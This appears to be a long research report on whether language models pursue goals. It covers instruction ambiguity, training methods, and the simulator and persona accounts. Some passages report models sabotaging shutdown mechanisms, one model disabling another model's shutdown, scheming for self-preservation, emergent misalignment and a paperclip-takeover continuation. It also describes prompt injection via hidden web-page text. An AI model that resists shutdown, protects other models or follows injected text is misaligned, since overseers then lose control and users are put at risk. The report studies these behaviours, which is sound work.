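### Separate goal inputs and a single stream of text

In the agents that inspired the theorem's definition, goals are clearly distinct from observations. Richens and colleagues cite work on universal value functions, which estimate V(s, g), the total reward an agent can expect from state s when pursuing goal g. They also cite reinforcement learning agents that receive goals as temporal-logic formulas. The logic defines what each formula means, so these agents have an interpretation map.

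A separate input can also hold ordinary language. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model writes a plan in words, and a separate policy π(a | o, g) takes that plan as g. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to encode the camera image and another for the instruction. A learned label marks whether the system is receiving an instruction or an action. If a sign in the camera image reads "turn back", the system encodes it as part of the image, so it cannot replace the instruction.

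A language model receives all its input in one stream. This may include a system prompt, a user's request, worked examples, program output, and emails or web pages that other people wrote, any of which may contain imperative sentences. Zhu assumes that the agent is given its task and has to infer only facts about its environment, but a language model has to infer the task as well. If a user asks for a summary of an email that ends with "please forward this to the whole team", the model has to treat that request as part of the text to summarise.

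Even in experiments with explicit goals, the goal can be hard to separate from the description of the environment. In the grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the instruction is to reach the goal square, but the map shows where that square is. Moving the goal therefore also changes the description of the surroundings that the model receives.

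Developers partly address this problem by marking where each piece of text comes from and training models to rank the sources. Typically the system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank text that the model retrieves with a tool. But the markers are also tokens in the stream, and the model has learned to follow the ranking only more or less reliably. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, for instance by hiding text in a web page that tells any model reading it to send them a file.

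An observer can still stipulate that the user's request is the goal and everything else is history. If injected text diverts the model, that counts as a failure, just as misreading the goal does. The formalism still applies when the goal and history share a single stream, but the bound is harder to satisfy.

Treating a prompt as a goal input complicates the interpretation map. A system prompt may say "reply only in English" while the user asks for French, so the goal depends on the whole context and on which parts take priority. The user may also change the request halfway through, whereas the theorem's agent has one goal for the entire trajectory. An observer could treat the new request as the start of a new trajectory, but would then have to decide which messages count as new goals.

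### How training ties instructions to outcomes

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't by itself make it treat an instruction as its goal. On the internet, the text after an instruction may be a reply, a joke or another instruction, and a model that has only learned to continue text may produce any of these. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which the model imitates example answers, teaches it to respond by carrying out the instruction, although imitation alone involves no check on what the response achieves.

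Hindsight relabelling, a technique from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, uses the outcomes of failed attempts for training. When an agent aims for one outcome and reaches another, the outcome it reached becomes the goal, and the attempt becomes a successful example. Zhang and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in 2023. Their model answers questions, a script checks the answers and rewrites each instruction to match the result, and the model learns to give that answer under the new instruction. An extra term in the training objective lowers the probability of an output under other instructions, to stop the model from responding to all of them in the same way. On 12 reasoning tasks, the method beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm by 11.2% on average and imitation of correct answers alone by 32.6%. But because the script checks only whether an answer is correct,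 the instructions distinguish few goals.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabelling to agents that browse the web and use tools. Suppose an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one slightly over the price limit. It has failed the original request, but the run is a good example of how to compare suppliers. One language model writes a new request that the run satisfies, and a second must confirm that it does. On held-out tasks from the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, training with relabelled failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. Models trained on the same failures with their original requests did 12 to 13 points worse than models trained on the relabelled runs. This is good evidence that matching the request to the outcome matters, beyond the effect of training on more runs.

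When goals are given in language, someone has to work out which instruction an attempt satisfied. In older work, the goal was a position or an image, and the agent could record where it ended up. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model videos of a robot's failures. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put the tape there instead, the model relabels the attempt as putting the tape in the bowl. It can also label an attempt as accomplishing nothing or as uncertain. On a physical robot arm, this method raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 22%.

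Relabelling means choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour, which would invalidate a test. It is harmless in training as long as the new instruction keeps its ordinary meaning, because in later attempts the robot still has to carry out the instructions it receives.

Xu and colleagues also report how much the instruction influenced the robot's actions. At a typical step, the action's probability under the new instruction was 0.94 times its probability under the original one. Multiplying these ratios over a whole attempt typically gave about two in a trillion. Someone looking only at single steps might therefore conclude that the robot was ignoring its instructions.

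Reinforcement learning on prompted tasks makes the link between instruction and outcome most explicit. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) writes the reward as R(y, x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For agents, *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes functions that check the environment after the agent finishes. A language model invents new tasks together with their checks. Each prompt and its check are in effect one entry in an interpretation map, and this entry exists before the agent acts on the prompt.

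This kind of training maximises average success over the tasks developers include, while the regret bound limits the shortfall on every goal in a set. A model that completes 95% of its tasks may fail the other 5% every time. If those tasks are achievable, its worst-case failure rate over the set is 1.

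## Which goal an ambiguous instruction specifies

A person who types "clean up this folder" has usually not decided exactly what counts as success, unlike a developer who writes a task with an automatic check. The instruction doesn't determine whether many trajectories are successes or failures, so the agent has no failure rate until someone classifies them.

### Three goals for one folder

Suppose the folder contains three versions of a report, a photo, and a log file from a program that crashed. The instruction could express any of these goals:

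- Discard: eventually the agent reports that it has finished, and at that moment the log is gone and the other four files are where they were.
- Sort: eventually the agent reports that it has finished, and at that moment all five files are in subfolders by type, with none left outside.
- Sort without deleting: eventually the agent either reports that it has finished or deletes something, and at that moment it is reporting, with all five files in subfolders by type.

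In the theorem's notation, each of these is an "eventually" sub-goal followed by a "now" sub-goal, so the goal depth is 2. If the goals did not end with a report, an agent could achieve both discard and sort by sorting the files, putting them back and then deleting the log. The notation can also express a prohibition, because only the first occasion counts for an "eventually" sub-goal. In the last goal, any deletion before the report makes the attempt fail.

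Suppose an agent copies each file into a subfolder, deletes the original and reports that it has finished. It makes a mistake in 5 runs out of 100, while the best possible agent would always achieve any of the three goals. The same behaviour then has a failure rate of 0.05 if the goal is to sort, 1 if it is to discard, and 1 if it is to sort without deleting.

If the user would accept any of these results, the goal is the disjunction of the three formulas, an ordinary composite goal on which the agent's failure rate is 0.05. But often the user has one result in mind. No run can achieve both discard and sort, so an agent's chances of achieving them after the same four words add up to at most 1. However capable the agent is, its failure rate on at least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more, which is too high for Cifuentes's version of the theorem. To do better, it needs more information from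 the folder or the user.

### Unclear and missing information

An instruction is ambiguous if it has several reasonable meanings. It is underspecified if it leaves out requirements the user cares about. For example, "sort these files by type" is underspecified if the user also wants nothing deleted. A model may also respond differently to two wordings that mean the same thing, but that is a weakness of the model, not the instruction.

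In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents get incomplete instructions. They wrote six weaker versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. One task is to give an exact line count of a file. In the ambiguous-goal version, the user asks for a suitable summary of the file, and in the missing-goal version, the user names the file but not what to produce. Five models ran each version in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. The evaluators always applied the original requirements, including any that the agent had not seen.

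| Instruction | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the difference between "sort" and "sort without deleting" on a larger scale. Agents that didn't know the constraints completed as many tasks as fully informed agents, but none of their runs counted as a success. They nearly always followed the same constraints when they knew them, so the zero success rate is weak evidence about their competence. The benchmark also offers agents tools that the constraints forbid, which probably makes violations more common than in ordinary use.

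Some agents given unclear goals sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, but they got no reply and their runs usually counted as failures. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% where it was ambiguous. The gain is probably smaller for ambiguous goals because an agent that already has a plausible interpretation is less likely to ask.

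Models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper, three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two asked, on average, about halfway through their actions. The rate also varied by harness in AM-Bench, where agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks under one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the others.

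*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found that agents succeeded more reliably over repeated attempts when the instructions spelled out the success criteria.

Models can often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. Without being told, they met 70.7% of requirements about format but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

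What a model does when a prompt omits a requirement can also change between versions. After a 2024 update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write easily skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. An interpretation map therefore can't treat default behavior as part of an instruction's meaning, because the meaning would then change with each release. Developers also can't simply state every requirement, because performance fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, although newer models may handle long lists better.

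### Rewording that keeps the meaning

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's prompt robustness as its accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This is a sensible measure of how many tasks an agent will complete when they are reworded. It is less suitable for extraction, because an agent that solves 70 out of 100 tasks in either wording scores 1 even if the rewording changes the outcome of 60 of them.

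*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four vision-language models that answer questions about tissue samples. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Its labels under three reworded system prompts matched its original labels in 84% to 89% of cases, though some of the disagreement may be ordinary randomness between runs.

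Other results are mixed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording science questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points in two small models with 7 billion parameters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models over 262 reworded questions. That paper excluded every rewording that either of two judges rejected, which may partly explain the difference, since a model that reads correctly can change its answer when a rewording slightly changes the meaning.

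*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much apparent prompt sensitivity to prompts that fail to state the task or list the permitted answers. Clear instructions and worked examples greatly reduced it. Most studies of prompt sensitivity use single questions, but *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent's misreading can carry over into all its later actions.

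Rewording would harm extraction much more if it changed answers on lopsided bets than if it only changed the choice between two bets with nearly equal chances. Changes of the second kind move the switching point by a step or so, which matters little over many trials. Average rates of disagreement, like those above, don't distinguish these cases.

### Random and systematic misreading

Suppose an agent reads its goal correctly with probability q, independently on each run. When it reads correctly, its failure rate is δ, and when it misreads, it never succeeds. Its overall failure rate is then

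1 − q(1 − δ)

For q = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the failure rate is 0.28. The theorem for partly random agents requires a failure rate below 0.5, so with δ = 0.1, q must be above about 0.56.

As long as q is above this threshold, random misreading does little harm. For a transition with p = 0.7 and goals with 1,000 trials, Cifuentes's error bound rises only from 0.020 to 0.024 when the failure rate goes from 0.1 to 0.28. If an agent places the right bet in 80% of runs at every k, the switching point doesn't move, because the right bet is always the more likely one. The main drawback is that an observer needs more runs. If the right bet comes up only 56% of the time, the observer needs a few hundred runs per goal to be fairly sure which action is more likely.

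Repeated runs don't correct a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as counting a neighbouring state as a success. The same misreading is harmless if it occurs in a minority of runs, because the correct reading still determines the more likely action, but it determines the estimate if it occurs in most runs.

Two agents with the same q, such as 0.8, can therefore have very different failure rates. An agent that misreads each instruction one time in five has a failure rate of 0.28 in the example, but one that always misreads the same fifth of its instructions has a failure rate of 1.

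AM-Bench gives some evidence about which pattern is closer to the truth, since each agent attempted each version of a task three times. On the incomplete instructions, deepseek-v4-flash succeeded in 24.8% of runs. If every run had that same independent chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in three attempts on 57.5% of tasks and all three times on 1.5%. The actual figures were 39.9% and 11.0%, so its successes and failures cluster by task. Differences in task difficulty surely explain part of this clustering, but it would also occur if the model tends to interpret an instruction the same way each time.

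*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) offers more direct evidence of systematic error. It varied how clearly instructions for managing computer systems were written, in 69 families of tasks, while keeping the environment and the correct safe action fixed. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions did not clearly identify the right one, a pattern the paper describes as systematic across the five agent configurations it tested.

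### Shutdown and unclear priorities

Sometimes two clear instructions conflict and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism when it would interrupt their work. This could suggest that the models have a drive to survive. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation by changing the instructions in a similar environment.

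In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro fetched maths problems one at a time with a command and had to submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that fetching the next one would shut the machine down. A model that obeyed the notice would never submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to fetch the next problem, and they ran each version 1,000 times:

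- With no advance warning about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs.
- When the user had said beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%.
- When the user had also said that this took precedence over all other instructions, it complied in 100%.

Compliance stayed at 100% when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they submitted their answers.

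The model's written reasoning suggests that it considered at least three goals: finishing the maths, allowing the shutdown, and treating the shutdown as a puzzle to find a way to do both. When the user had only asked it to allow a shutdown, its reasoning in 89% of non-compliant runs raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. Changing a few sentences of the prompt changed which goal it seemed to pursue, while its weights, and any drives they might contain, stayed the same.

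This is good evidence that the original behaviour came largely from unclear priorities, but it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival that a firm instruction can override. One can also object that the model still recognised shutdown as an obstacle to its task, reasoning that worries many safety researchers, and that prompts can't anticipate every such obstacle.

The exact wording also matters. Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than Google DeepMind's, even when the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's instructions in their own environment. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that behaviour depended on how clear and strong the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when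 it was in the user's message, which is surprising because the system prompt usually takes priority.

Unclear priorities probably don't explain every case of this kind. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later Google DeepMind study in which scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. But the article also describes an experiment by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model, even though the team's prompts had no such emphasis.

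### Prompts as evidence about goals

So far, this report has treated a prompt as a more or less accurate statement of a goal. On a rival view, a prompt is only evidence about what the user wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea for reward functions, before language models followed instructions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which they proposed in 2016, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

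"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) treats even an explicitly written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer who hasn't thought about lava sets rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt. The rewards are not reliable evidence about lava, so the robot should be cautious when it meets some.

In the folder example, the agent would assign each possible goal a probability and choose the action most likely to achieve the intended one. If it gives "sort" a probability of 0.5, "sort without deleting" 0.3 and "discard" 0.2, then copying the files and deleting the originals has a 0.5 chance of success, because it achieves only "sort". Moving the files has a 0.8 chance, because it achieves both "sort" and "sort without deleting". An agent that considered only the most likely goal would have no reason to prefer moving over copying and deleting, since both would sort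 the files.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applies the same view to current agents. In its main example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The researchers built 64 programming and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two. Eight leading models succeeded on 61% to 83% of tasks when all five requirements were stated, but their first attempts succeeded on only 3% to 28% when given the partial instruction.

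On the first attempt, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when their system prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence than when it told them to treat the instruction as complete. Still, they often ignored what they found. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and concluded that 72 failed because the agent mishandled evidence. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. Current models thus fit neither view very well, since they look beyond the literal instruction but are poor at inferring what the user needs.

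If a prompt is only evidence of the intended goal, it belongs with the agent's observations, and the goal in the theorem has to be the intended goal. An interpretation map from prompts to goals is still possible, but it must take into account the project as well as the prompt's words. For example, "Add a retry module" rules out charging customers twice only because of how the project's payment system behaves. Extraction could then be circular, because the observer may need to know how the environment works before knowing which goal the prompt expresses.

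An observer running an extraction experiment can avoid most of this ambiguity by stating the whole goal and saying that nothing else matters, but the model still has to accept this as true. Few users want an agent to bet on the number of successes in ten trials, so a model that treats prompts as evidence could reasonably infer that the prompt is a trick, as Gemini did with the shutdown notice.

### Writing the goal out in full

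Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural tests need more precise goals than we usually have. When a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it. A test has to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one added condition, but the same behaviour often fits both. For example, an agent that sorts files by only moving them satisfies both "sort the files" and "sort the files without deleting any".

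This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover an unknown goal, but less so for extraction, because the observer can write the chosen goal into the prompt. Researchers already do this in simple environments. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and score each attempt by the tower's height. In the grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, standard search algorithms find the best route to the marked square. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

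A precise prompt doesn't guarantee equally precise behaviour. In one of the grid worlds, gpt-oss-20b had to reach a square in a grid that also contained a key with no door to open. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Its suboptimal moves went towards the key 75% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard could fairly ask whether its goal was the square alone or the square and, if convenient, the key. The answer doesn't affect the regret bound, because the model almost always achieved the stated goal.

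The theorem's temporal-logic formulas, with their strictly ordered sub-goals, are harder to convey than a marked square. There is little evidence about how well language models follow such formulas. The closest result comes from another of these grid worlds, where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach the square. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. But the prompt was in English, the goal had only three stages, and the locked door meant they had to be completed in order.

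Current models can probably read a short formula, but they may not act on it correctly over a long run. "Next" sub-goals, which must be met at the very next step, may be the hardest for an agent that normally retries after an error. A test could give a model the same goals as formulas and in English, in an environment with known probabilities, and check whether it makes the same opening bets for both versions.

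## Role-play and the question of what is pursuing the goal

Some researchers would deny that a language model pursues any goal, even when it reads its prompt correctly and finishes the task. In their view, the model continues a text as one of the text's characters would. Given a prompt about a helpful assistant and a messy folder, it writes what such an assistant would write. The goal of tidying the folder then belongs to the assistant character, just as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet rather than to the actor playing him.

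### Simulators and their characters

The idea owes much to "Simulators", a 2022 online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares models trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to physics. Janus similarly argues that the network is a rule for continuing text (a simulator), while goals and knowledge belong to the characters in the text (simulacra). One network can simulate two characters with opposite goals in the same scene, and both disappear when the scene ends.

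janus argues that pretraining doesn't give a network the goal of predicting text well, because an agent with that goal would try to make its text easier to predict and would resist shutdown, and pretraining gives a network no reason to do either. The network never acts on its predictions during pretraining, so training can't reward it for the consequences of an action. This is a good argument about pretraining, but it doesn't apply to current agents, whose training also rewards them for the results of their commands.

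*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. It describes a chatbot as a language model with a hidden opening text that introduces a character and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the dialogue as someone of that description would. The conversation keeps adding to the description, so a user can turn the character into a rejected lover or a rogue AI.

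The model also never settles on a single character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. In their account, a range of characters is likewise consistent with the text at each point, and every new token narrows the range. They write that it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the network has no goals of its own behind these characters. On this view, a user who provokes threats or abuse hasn't uncovered the network's true self.

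The twenty-questions example depends on the object being secret. A prompted goal is in the text from the start, and the theorem's policy takes only a goal and a history as input, so it needs no private commitments. The lack of commitment matters more when the prompt leaves the goal open. An agent told to "clean up this folder" may have listed the files without having decided whether to sort or discard them, and a second run from the same point could make the other choice. As Shanahan and colleagues note, a model can avoid the problem by recording its choice in hidden notes.

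They limit their account to models without fine-tuning. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the role-play picture, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Today's widely used agents have all gone through extensive post-training, so the account must be extended before it applies to them.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the network has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work.

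Post-training then supplies evidence about one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, and training favours hypotheses about the Assistant that would have predicted y. In symbols, this resembles Bayesian updating:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose the network initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to its being helpful. A malicious programmer would put a security flaw in half of its programs, and a helpful one in 1% of them. A single training example with a flaw raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the prompts in those examples had asked for flawed code, both characters would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

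These numbers are illustrative, but real models show the same pattern. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can make it express a desire to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. A model trained to use archaic bird names later claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the nineteenth century. Another model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of such answers.

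Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about having a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have produced that goal, but a model generating a plausible secret for an AI character would easily produce it.

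Further evidence comes from interpretability research, which can break a network's activity down into features, or patterns that tend to occur with particular concepts. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active both when the model is threatened with shutdown and when it processes text about people panicking. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, strengthening or weakening a "toxic persona" feature increases or reduces the bad behaviour, and the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study found a direction in networks' activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

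This is strong evidence that networks build the Assistant from the same material as other characters, but weaker evidence that the Assistant explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make them seem more dominant than they are. Their model is also hard to refute. They describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised. No ordinary character would do this, and they attribute it to a network failing to depict one. They may well be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any strange behaviour.

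### Whether anything besides the Assistant has goals

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where agency might come from, and they do not claim that the Assistant is the only source of goals. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred results. The last column below shows how each view applies to prompted goals.

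| View | What has goals | What could happen to a prompted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | The Assistant pursues it as well as the network can depict |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited sense, a simple mechanism that selects them | The mechanism selects characters for some other purpose, such as keeping users engaged |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a friendly mask) | The network itself | The network abandons the goal when it conflicts with its own |
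| Actor | A second human-like character who plays the Assistant | The second character only pretends to pursue it |
| Narrative | Arguably, the story | The plot corrupts the Assistant, though the Assistant never planned it |

The router view matters most for the theorem, because it separates what a system does from what any of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest.

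Evidence from current models on these views is mixed. Outside the usual conversation format, post-trained models mostly behave like plain text predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show them there too.

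But there are exceptions. In one experiment, a user's message stated that a coin flip would decide whether the Assistant worked out a probability for two dice or wrote a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads", which selected the dice task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 variants, while the model without post-training typically gave each result about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Defenders of the operating system view can call this leakage from one character into others, and defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired preferences of its own. The experiment also shows why an observer shouldn't read probabilities about the world directly from a model's text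 predictions, since the model has presumably learned that coins are fair.

A general argument for the account is that learning usually reuses existing abilities, and a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to satisfy its post-training. But networks that start from random weights have learned to play superhuman chess through reinforcement learning alone, so agency can develop without any characters. More reinforcement learning could therefore weaken the account. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they remain unsure which view is right.

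### Reading desires from behaviour

According to interpretationism in the philosophy of mind, asking what lies behind the character is largely a mistake. Its main proponents, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

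Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against this standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They find coding agents hard to dismiss because such an agent breaks a task into parts, writes a plan, runs tests and changes course when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and wants to achieve. But they also give reasons for doubt. The agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session begins without memories of the last, and the agent's tendencies come from pretraining, post-training and prompts, with no clear order of priority among them.

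Two of these doubts do not apply when the question is whether a model is a goal-conditioned agent. An externally supplied goal may be a poor sign of desire, but the agent in the theorem must be given its goals from outside. That agent also doesn't need memory that lasts beyond the task, because its policy depends only on the goal and the history of the current trajectory.

Goldstein and Levinstein take the problem of instability most seriously. If a small change in the prompt's wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as finding various ways to reach one goal. One reply they suggest is that each session might be a separate agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different behaviour in each session. They leave the question open and call for tests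 of how well a model's strategies hold up when the prompt changes.

The second reply makes the role-play objection harder to state. If a model tidies folders, plays chess and writes poems because it wants to please whoever is asking, then the folder goal belongs to the character only in the sense that a cleaner's goal of a tidy office belongs to the employer, and the cleaner still pursues that goal. But a model that wanted to please might also prefer a result that looks good to one that meets the stated goal, and it would fail more often wherever the two differ.

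Dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to behave in certain ways, reach similar conclusions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that dispositionalists must check whether all of an agent's tendencies together are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. This test is much more demanding than a regret bound, which covers the agent's performance on one set of goals in one environment. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and a record of success rates wouldn't show whether an agent's goals do this.

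*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that looking inside a network cannot replace studying its behaviour, and that attributions of belief and desire to AI systems should start with behaviour.

### Make-believe and libraries

Other philosophers explain a chatbot's apparent goals by what its users do. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within a game of make-believe, in which the user imagines that a character is speaking. His main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played a therapist called DOCTOR. The programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along, like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, than that she was deluded, as many people have concluded. In his view,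 DOCTOR was a fictional character and the program was a prop, like a doll that children pretend is a baby.

Extraction may still be possible on this position, because Mallory argues that people can learn about the real world from such games. We treat the marks on a pocket calculator's screen as answers, even though it doesn't literally answer questions, and we learn from them because they reliably correspond to correct sums. An observer could likewise treat a model's opening actions as bets and recover p, provided that the actions depend on the goal in the right way. Fictionalism fits agents less well than chatbots, because an agent that deletes a log file has removed it from the disk, whatever anyone imagines. Mallory also restricts his theory to chatbots that existed when he wrote.

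Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a similar conclusion about meaning in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions are behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Even if they are right, this does not undermine the interpretation map, because the map assigns goals to the prompt, which a person wrote and meant, and the model's output only has to be a command that software can run.

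Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans offered an alternative to the debate about characters in a 2025 article in *Science*. They argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than agents in the making. Such technologies help people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a language model has no wants of its own, just as a library has none.

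In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this view that compares models to photocopiers and printing presses. Models produce sentences nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for the view, but they reply on its behalf that new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They find it harder to explain how a model can refer to something new, for instance by inventing a name and then using it, because no earlier author gave the name a meaning to inherit. This difficulty would disappear if the model had intentions of its own, and interpretationists can say that it does.

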